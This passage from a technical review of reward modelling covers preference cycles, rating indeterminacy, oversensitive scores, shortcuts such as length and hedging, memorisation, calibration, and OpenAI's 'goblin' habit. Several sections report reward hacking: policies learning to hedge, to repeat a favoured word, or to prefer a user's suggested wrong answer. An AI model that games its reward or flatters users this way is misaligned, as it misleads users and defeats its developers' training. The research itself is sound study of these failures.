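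$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true 67% for each pair would reach 0.637. Three responses that everyone considers equally good would also get equal scores, so equal scores can mean either a cycle or indifference.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also studied a model in which each annotator ranks responses at random, picking them one at a time with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. In this model, with at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches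 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

This is a theoretical limit, and it gives no estimate of how often cycles occur in real preference data. One cycle somewhere among hundreds of responses is enough for the theorem, even if it involves three mediocre answers that no policy would give. Datasets with two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle within a prompt at all, so they cannot show whether cycles are common. (Language-model judges can produce cycles on their own, which is a matter of the judge's consistency and not of the annotators'.)

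Liu and colleagues discuss an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to predict the chance that one response beats another, without giving either a score. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to write the response that people would prefer. In the three-way cycle above, the best strategy is to give each response a third of the time. The researchers proved that the solution mixes several responses unless one response beats every other by a majority. Nash learning avoids the limit for policy training, but it does not help a developer who needs one number per response, such as to filter a dataset.

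### When several ratings are reasonable

One person may also consider several labels equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It causes problems when raters must choose one label. Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 20% think it clearly is not, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If this last group answers "toxic" nine times out of ten, 76% of the labels will be "toxic". If they do so one time in ten, 44% will be. A filter that removes whatever most raters call toxic would remove the comment in the first case and keep it in the second, although the raters' opinions are the same in both.

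In an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the researchers express this as

$$O = F E \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the distribution of the raters' considered opinions, $E$ describes careless errors, $F$ describes how raters choose when they find several options reasonable, and $O$ is the distribution of labels that a developer sees. People and language models tend to choose differently in ambiguous cases, so a judge can appear to disagree with people who would have accepted its answer. The remedy is to let raters select every option they find reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, choosing a judge by its agreement with single-choice labels gave a judge that was up to 31% worse than the one chosen with the fuller labels.

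Preference pairs cause the same problem when annotators cannot declare a tie. The label also does not record the reason for the choice, and with only two options, a judge can guess the right one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' explanations with ones written by people. When the judges picked the right winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation was flawed 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34% of the time.

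### Accurate and oversensitive at once

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward models are often oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. One of its prompts is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles events. The table gives two popular reward models' scores for seven of the eight names tested.

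| Answer | Correct | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Strýcová and Hsieh 6.5 points apart, although they won the women's doubles together. It also scores Farah, a correct answer, below Sock, an incorrect one. Reinforcement learning on scores like these would train a policy to answer "Djokovic" and avoid "Farah". That does little harm here, but if the gaps came from style, the policy would learn to write in the higher-scoring style.

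The researchers propose two measures to replace plain accuracy. Let $u$ be a response's true quality and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which a score gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response scores higher by more than the tolerance, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses count as tied:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

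$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% on the Wimbledon prompt, with a tolerance of 3 points. Ordinary benchmarks of preference pairs measure only discriminative ability, because one response in each pair is always supposed to be better.

A reward model can order every unequal pair correctly and still be oversensitive. To show this, Viswanathan and colleagues write the score as

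$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y)$$

Quality $u$ takes whole-number values, $s$ is the number of points per level of quality, $d$ is the prompt offset, and $\eta$ is the part of the score unrelated to quality, which is smaller than $s/2$ in size. If $a$ is at least one level better than $b$, quality adds at least $s$ points to the gap between their scores. The unrelated parts cannot reduce that gap by as much as $s$, so $a$ always scores higher. If $a$ and $b$ are equally good, the gap is $\eta(a) - \eta(b)$, which is almost never zero.

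For example, let $s = 2$ and $d = 0$, with two levels of quality. Bad answers then score between −1 and 1, and good answers between 1 and 3. Every good answer beats every bad one, but two good answers can be almost 2 points apart, and the average gap between a good answer and a bad one is only 2 points.

A tolerance helps only partly. If $\eta$ is spread evenly over its range and $\epsilon$ is measured in units of $s$, then $D = 1 - \epsilon^2/2$ for responses one level apart, and $\text{Spec} = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$ for equally good ones. A tolerance of 0.1 gives a $D$ of 99.5% and a $\text{Spec}$ of 19%. The best average of the two is 83%, at a tolerance of two-thirds. Replacing each score by "above 1" or "below 1" would give 100% on both measures, but only if the cut-off is in the right place and the unrelated part of the score is small. The second condition can fail, as it does for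 Farah's score. If $\eta$ is normally distributed, and so has no upper limit, the researchers proved that a cut-off still improves the average of the two measures but no longer makes them perfect.

### Grouping responses by score

In practice nobody knows the right cut-offs, so the researchers estimate them for each prompt with a method that needs no further training. It relies on dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units. Repeating this while the model scores a response, known as Monte Carlo dropout, gives a rough measure of how uncertain the score is. The method has five steps:

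1. Score each response to the prompt four times, with a random 2% of the units switched off each time.
2. Calculate the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of each response's scores.
3. For each pair of responses, treat the scores as independent and normally distributed, and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a chosen width $\Delta$.
4. Group the responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold $p^*$ for every pair within a group.
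5. Rank the groups by average score, and replace each response's score with its group's rank.

For Skywork V1, the researchers used $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. Suppose each score in the Wimbledon example has a standard deviation of 2, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, so the probability that they differ by less than 10 is 86%, and they can share a group. Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart, which is too far to share a group. For Farah and Sock, the probability is more than 99%, so they can also share a group. The method would therefore remove the reversed order but treat a correct and an incorrect answer as equal.

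The output is a rank within one prompt, so grouping, like centering, suits policy training and not pooled selection.

The researchers tested the method on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which contains prompts with several correct answers. They set the tolerance at 10% of each prompt's spread of scores. The last column gives the benchmark's own measure, which depends mostly on whether a model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. Each cell shows the percentage before and after grouping.

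| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Before grouping, all four models treated most pairs of equally good answers as different. For every model, grouping raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity but lowered the benchmark's own measure. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the benchmark tolerates a lot of oversensitivity. Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping did not help, and using 12 dropout samples instead of four made no difference, so the chosen width may matter more than the estimate of uncertainty.

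### Training policies on grouped scores

A better test of grouping is whether it improves the policies trained on the scores. In one experiment, researchers deliberately built an irrelevant preference into the reward model. Most of its training pairs compared a response that followed the instructions with one that did not. The other 10% or 20% compared two equally correct responses and favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". With 20% of such pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge so much that it followed instructions less well. Its answer to a riddle about a casino came to repeat "possibly" many times, while the policy trained on grouped scores ended up giving a plain answer. Even with 10%, training on raw scores eventually reduced correctness. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

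The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four real reward models, using 30,000 prompts with checkable answers and 30,000 from ordinary chatbot conversations. They used GRPO with two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and repeated each run three times. They then tested the policies on IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), on which the starting model scored 77.5, 77.3 and 47.2. Of the 24 comparisons across the three tests, grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no clear difference in 14. These are the average MATH scores:

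| Reward model | Weak penalty: raw | Weak penalty: grouped | Strong penalty: raw | Strong penalty: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

On MATH, grouping helped mostly by preventing damage. The largest improvements came with ArmoRM, where training on raw scores had ruined some policies, and even the improved policies scored below the starting model's 47.2. With Skywork V1, the gains were at most 1.6 points. With Skywork V2, the score fell from 51.6 to 33.4. One of the three runs collapsed, which made the standard deviation 28 points, and the fall does not count as a clear regression only because of that large spread. These results all come from one small base model and one training algorithm.

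### Predicting a range of ratings

Another approach keeps the disagreement and has the reward model predict a distribution of ratings for each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a model that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen response $c$ beats the rejected response $r$ is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher:

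$$P(c \succ r) = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{t < s} p_r(t)$$

Suppose the model predicts that one response has a 50% chance of scoring 2 and a 50% chance of scoring 8, and that another is certain to score 5. Both average 5, but only the first is divisive, and a single score would not show that difference. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's score distribution has the same fixed shape and only its position can vary.

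The method can also use labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to push a response's probability into the matching part of the scale, which ties the scores to an absolute level of quality. With these labels, a 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 68.5% without them and 64.5% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge that writes a critique first. Those benchmarks test whether a model picks the better response, so they do not show whether a wide distribution means that people disagree. It may not, because the formula gives no credit for equal ratings. When labels for two equally good responses split evenly, the model can lower its loss by spreading out its predictions so that the ratings rarely coincide.

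The categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues avoids this problem by counting equal ratings as half a win for each response. They tested distributional models on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. In a version that predicts a mean and a variance, the share of variation explained by the response itself was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture revealed the hidden context, even though the model was not given the instruction that applied to each label. Scoring responses by the average of the categorical model's distribution ranked harmful answers above safe ones 32.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Scoring by a very low point of the distribution instead, which penalises responses that some annotators would hate, reduced this to 13.4% and left the accuracy on helpfulness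 at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also trained distributional models, using every annotator's label. These separated divisive pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether averages are good enough

Many developers only need a score that reflects what people prefer on average, rather than one that suits every person, and averages can be stable even when individual preferences vary. If 70% of people prefer one response, a majority of three random annotators picks it 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it about 98% of the time. Forced choices between equally good responses can also average out. If annotators pick at random, the labels split evenly and the best-fitting score gap is zero.

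Siththaranjan and colleagues made this reply precise. They proved that, under mild conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average benefit if the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Ordinary noise, such as lapses of attention, may come close to meeting these requirements.

Some of the evidence supports the reply. Most pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were not divergent. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferences of new labellers almost as accurately as those of the labellers in the training data, so they had learned something that people share. But all of those labellers belonged to the same team of contractors, so the result is weak evidence about groups with different needs.

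The condition fails when people disagree much more about some responses than about others, as they do with refusals, long answers, and harmful but helpful answers. The consequences can be serious, as with the 25.1% failure rate on the mixed data. Adding annotators does not help in such cases, because it only measures the same mixture of preferences more precisely. It also does not remove a preference that most annotators share. If 60% of people choose the more hedged of two equally correct answers, that answer gets the higher score however many people vote, and a policy can raise its score by hedging.

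Averaging ratings instead of choices would solve the Pell Grant problem, because regression on ratings learns the average benefit, which reflects how much people care. But it also gives more influence to whoever reports the most extreme ratings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

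## The view that reward models learn shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar text

Some features accompany good responses without making them good. Longer answers often contain more useful content, for example, so a reward model that just rewards length will match many of the labels. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on detecting this problem during training, calls it shortcut learning and lists formatting, confident phrasing and template-like wording among the other common shortcuts. The scores become misleading on text where these features no longer accompany quality.

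### Why a shortcut lowers the training loss

Suppose people prefer the longer response in 70% of the training pairs. The reward model can also compare content, but comparing content identifies the preferred response in only 65% of pairs, whether or not that response is the longer one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model then counts content and length separately. It adds $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62, to the score of the response with the better-looking content, and $\ln(0.70/0.30)$, or about 0.85, to the score of the longer one.

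The length bonus is larger than the content bonus, so this model always gives the longer response the higher score. The table compares it with a model that scores only content.

| | Content only | Content and length |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.647 | 0.572 |
| Accuracy if people prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy if they prefer it in 50% | 65% | 50% |
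| Accuracy if they prefer it in 30% | 65% | 30% |

The shortcut lowers the training loss and raises accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. More pairs of this kind would only make the estimate of the 0.85 more precise.

A more general result comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs with the same kind of loss but without a separate reward model. Take one feature that measures quality and one irrelevant feature, such as length. When score gaps are small, their solution gives the irrelevant feature a weight proportional to

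$$m_s - \frac{b}{a}\,m_q$$

On average, preferred responses exceed rejected ones by $m_q$ in quality and $m_s$ in length. The average squared difference in quality is $a$, and the average product of the quality and length differences is $b$, which is positive if better responses tend to be longer.

The weight on length is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly, which they do if people choose by quality alone and the model measures quality perfectly. In practice, some people like length for its own sake and no network measures quality perfectly, so length gets some weight. The model can also learn a negative weight, which penalises length, if better responses tend to be longer but preferred responses are not longer than rejected ones on average.

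Moya and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Five irrelevant facts, including the size of the lobby and the year of renovation, correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs that kept this correlation, in 74% when the researchers suppressed it, and in 64% when they reversed it. The harm appears only when the correlation changes, so a test on similar data misses it. The experiment is artificial, because nobody can separate relevant from irrelevant features so cleanly in real preference data.

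### Length and hedging in current reward models

Shortcuts of this kind persist in released reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. To measure the effect of length, they collected school mathematics questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to about 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

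None of the five did. The oldest, a 2023 model based on a small network called DeBERTa, could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer models instead ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. The formula above suggests how this could overcorrect. Balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses sets $m_s$ to zero, and if length still correlates with quality, the weight on length becomes negative.

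The correlation between score and length is weaker when a reward model ranks many answers from the same source. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts and found that the correlation within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Across the prompts of RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for the leaderboard's best model. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since better responses can be longer.

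Hedging had a larger effect. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the incorrect one did not. All five models also preferred incorrect answers without the hedge to the same answers with it, so they rewarded confidence even when the answer was wrong. Preferring a direct answer to a hedged one is reasonable only if both are correct.

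### What reward models memorise

Every shortcut has exceptions, such as a pair in which people preferred the shorter response. A large network can fit those pairs by memorising them one at a time, and its training accuracy then looks the same as if it had learned a better rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorization. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, it is

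$$\text{CM} = E\big[p(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{trained on the pair}\big] - E\big[p(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{not trained on it}\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response, and $E$ is an average over several reward models. If models that trained on a pair give the preferred response 95% on average and models that did not give it 40%, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.55. A pair that follows a rule the models have learned gets a high probability either way, so its value is near zero.

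The researchers trained reward models on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They assigned all of a user's pairs to the same subsets so that a model could not learn the user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest. All the models started from the same one-billion-parameter language model.

The researchers used two datasets of conversations in which people labelled the answers to their own prompts. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, and the answers to each opening prompt come from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset, which the paper calls COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs, with all answers written by a single language model. The researchers trained a small network to predict how much each pair was memorized from features such as the difference in length, emotional tone, and whether one response refused the request. The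 network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

#### Memory goes to easy pairs

In both datasets, the models memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. Training on such a pair made the models much more confident about it, but a strong human preference made little difference to their accuracy on pairs they had not seen. A better reward model would recognise obvious cases by a general rule and memorise only subtle ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that a model can safely lower its loss by widening the score gap on easy pairs.

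Part of the result on PRISM may come from the training method, because the loss included the strength of each preference. This cannot explain the result on COMMUNITY, where the researchers estimated the strength afterwards from different people's choices on the same prompt.

#### Memory goes to accidents of the dataset

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never received this information, so they must have inferred it from the text. They ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. This helps on average, because some language models do write better responses. But on unseen pairs, the reward models did much worse when people had preferred the response from a generally unpopular language model, and they had to memorize pairs of this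 kind during training.

Released reward models show a weaker version of this effect. Fein and colleagues measured how much probability each of ten language models assigned to a response, compared with the other nine. A response that is unusually probable for one model resembles that model's own writing. For each reward model, the correlation between this resemblance and the score averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. A policy could therefore gain or lose reward for writing like a particular model.

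COMMUNITY has only one writer, so writer identity could not matter there. Instead, the models memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or topics. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models seem to have memorised something about how the dataset's creators gathered it, which does not help them score prompts from elsewhere.

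#### Length and compliance decide unseen pairs

The length and complexity of the responses influenced the models' preferences about twice as much on unseen pairs as on pairs in the training data. The models generally favoured the longer and more complex response, and memorised the exceptions. They also generally favoured responses that complied with the request over refusals, and had to memorise the pairs in which people preferred the refusal.

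A separate analysis that looked for patterns without a list of features gave a consistent result on PRISM. When models predicted a pair well with or without training on it, the preferred answer was long, neutral and compliant. In the pairs that required the most memorization, the preferred answer was brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs about politically charged topics were in between, and training on them helped less. People may reasonably prefer different answers on these topics, so some of the apparent failure to learn is disagreement in the labels.

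These models probably memorized more than a typical reward model would, because the researchers deliberately trained them for three passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A smaller run with a three-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with slightly more memorization and little improvement on unseen pairs. Both results provide little evidence about models above 10 billion parameters. The links between features and memorization are also correlations, which do not prove that a model used a particular feature.

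### Whether the score depends on the prompt

A response's length and tone can be seen without the prompt, so a reward model that relies on them can do fairly well while making little use of the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test for this called Contrast Instructions. It pairs prompts that look alike, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The correct answer to one is wrong for the other, although the two answers are similar in length, style and fluency.

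The test has two parts. In one, the reward model has to score the right answer to a prompt above the answer to a similar prompt. In the other, it has to score a response higher with the prompt that response answers than with a similar one. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models on question answering, translation, paraphrasing and summarisation, and averaged the results.

| | Right response for a prompt | Right prompt for a response |
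|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The same reward models were 75.6% accurate on ordinary preference pairs. Both responses in these pairs answer the same prompt, so a model can often find the better one without checking what the prompt asked. The models did worst on summaries, where they chose the summary of the right article only 47.7% of the time, even though the two articles could be about different people. The human figures are rough because they come from the researchers' own majority votes on 100 examples.

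The first column is better evidence than the second, because choosing the right prompt for a response requires comparing scores across prompts, and prompt offsets can distort that comparison.

Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The first learned from an ordinary reward model, and the second from a reward model with extra training on contrasting prompts. On 500 test questions, people preferred the second chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. Ratings of usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, and the average single-question score on MT-Bench, a benchmark that GPT-4 marks out of 10, rose from 3.44 to 3.89. Factual accuracy hardly changed, at 49.1% and 50.0%.

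Both chatbots' answers were nearly all on topic, with relevance ratings of about 92%. So training with a reward model that barely distinguishes a right answer from the answer to another question did not make the chatbot go off topic. One likely reason is that the chatbot already answered the question it was given when this training began, so the reward model rarely scored an answer to a different one.

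More recent reward models use the prompt more. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with a generic instruction, the models' average scores lost most of their useful information. But reward models are still weak at judging whether a response follows detailed instructions. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests this, the best model in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reached 67.8%, compared with 87.9% on factual questions. The conventional reward models they tested stayed below 50% on the instruction-following part. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that most attempts to weaken shortcuts penalise a particular feature, such as length, without encouraging the model to base its score on what the prompt asks for.

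### Confidence on unfamiliar text

A reward model that fails on unfamiliar text does less damage if the gaps between its scores also shrink, because smaller gaps imply less confidence. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the gaps shrink. It uses a DeBERTa reward model and the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, with the prompts, the responses or both translated into French, Spanish and German.

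They measured calibration with the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big|$$

This measure of calibration error sorts the $n$ predictions into ten groups by confidence, then takes the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy in each group $m$, which has $n_m$ predictions. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

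| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy much more than translating the prompts. The researchers also varied the unfamiliarity in small steps by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing anywhere from a few words to nearly all of them. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers had expected. This fits the Contrast Instructions results, although a well-written summary can look better than a bad one even to someone who has not read the original post.

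Changing a moderate number of words in the responses made the model overconfident, because its accuracy fell before its confidence did. Changing most of the words lowered its confidence too, which left it better calibrated than on normal text.

A plausible explanation is that a reward model's confidence depends only on the gap between two scores. A response with a few changed words still has many features that the model learned to score, so the gaps stay wide, but the changes make it harder to tell which response is better. The model might then be 80% confident and 65% accurate. When almost every word is random, both responses get similarly low scores, so the confidence drops towards 50%. Accuracy is also near 50% by then, so the model is well calibrated, but only because it is guessing with low confidence.

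Moderately unfamiliar text is therefore the riskiest for a developer who relies on the size of the gaps. The translated responses were in that range, and their results were similar to those from changing about 15% of the words. A policy in training would probably produce such text at some point too, since its text moves away from the reward model's training data gradually.

The good calibration on very unfamiliar text deserves less weight because the researchers kept the original labels after scrambling the summaries, and it is unclear whether people would still prefer the same one. The study also covers only one reward model and one kind of task. Fein and colleagues later tested the same DeBERTa model and four others, and it was the only one that could not recognise correct mathematics answers of normal length.

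Newer models do somewhat better on a related test by Fein and colleagues. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer to each question and recorded which version a reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence version highest on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and the low-confidence version highest on the others. The correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and correct ranking was 0.00 for the DeBERTa model. It was higher for the four newer models but still weak, ranging from 0.07 to 0.35.

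### Goblins in ChatGPT

A shortcut can affect responses to prompts on which the developer doesn't use the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality with instructions to use playful language.

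Answers written in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They had about 78 times as many mentions per answer as other responses.

#### What the reward got wrong

OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been near 50%. A prompt offset cannot explain this, because it would shift the scores of all outputs for the same task equally, so the reward itself must have favoured these words.

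A creature metaphor can be a good way to be playful. The mistake was to reward a particular word that often came with playfulness, so that a policy could get more reward by repeating it. OpenAI did not report how much the word raised the reward, or whether the reward came from a trained reward model, a language-model judge or something else. The case therefore shows that a learned preference for a word can affect a widely used product, but not that a reward model in the strict sense caused the problem.

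#### What training spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. As mentions rose in those outputs during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the instructions, although the absolute increase was smaller because the starting rate was much lower. The habit must have spread through the policy, which uses the same network weights for every prompt.

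Reusing the model's outputs as training data could strengthen the habit. Developers often train a model on examples that an earlier model wrote, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool. Correcting a reward does not by itself undo what a policy has already learned from it or remove the examples the policy has written.

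### Whether broader data and larger models help

Supporters of reward models can reply that most of these failures come from small models and narrow data. The best evidence for this is Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained the models on the 26 million that passed their checks. People verified a small part of the data with search engines and other tools, and language models used those examples to guide their labelling of more data.

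The RM-Bench benchmark varies style separately from content. In its easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that scored responses only on content would be equally accurate on all three.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
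| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with 14 million more pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter model in the first row did worse than chance on the hard pairs, so style usually outweighed content in its scores. The gap between easy and hard pairs in the last row is only about four points. The checks had rejected the additional 14 million pairs, which were used with their labels reversed.

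Size helps when the training data stay the same, as the two Qwen3 models show, but it is not enough. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters and did about as well on the hard pairs as the smallest Skywork model. The starting model also makes a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter models based on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 were trained on the same pairs, but their scores differed by 16 points.

The quality of the data mattered more than the amount. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the first reward model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. These results agree with the theory of Moya and colleagues, in which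 removing a shortcut requires changing the data rather than adding more of the same kind.

*WorldPM* (2025) found a steadier benefit from scale. It trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs from public forums. Increasing either data or model size made the models consistently less likely to be misled by deceptive features, and the larger models also improved on questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no such trend, as one would expect if people disagree about them.

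The improvement does not extend to every shortcut. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the newer models that penalised long answers and hedging included three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The researchers also tested agreement with the user by taking questions that each reward model could answer correctly, adding a wrong answer suggested by the user, and counting how often the model then favoured it. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so 43% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 24%, so size helped here too. The Llama 3.1 model, which had been far better at ignoring style, did so 31% of the time. Another recent 8-billion-parameter model, from the Allen Institute for AI, did so 58% of the time, close to the 63% of the old DeBERTa model.

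Benchmark scores may also overstate progress on unfamiliar text. Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2, on which reward models did markedly worse after prompts resembling common training data were removed. They recommend tests that hold out whole groups of users or response-writing models, so that a reward model cannot score well by recognising them.

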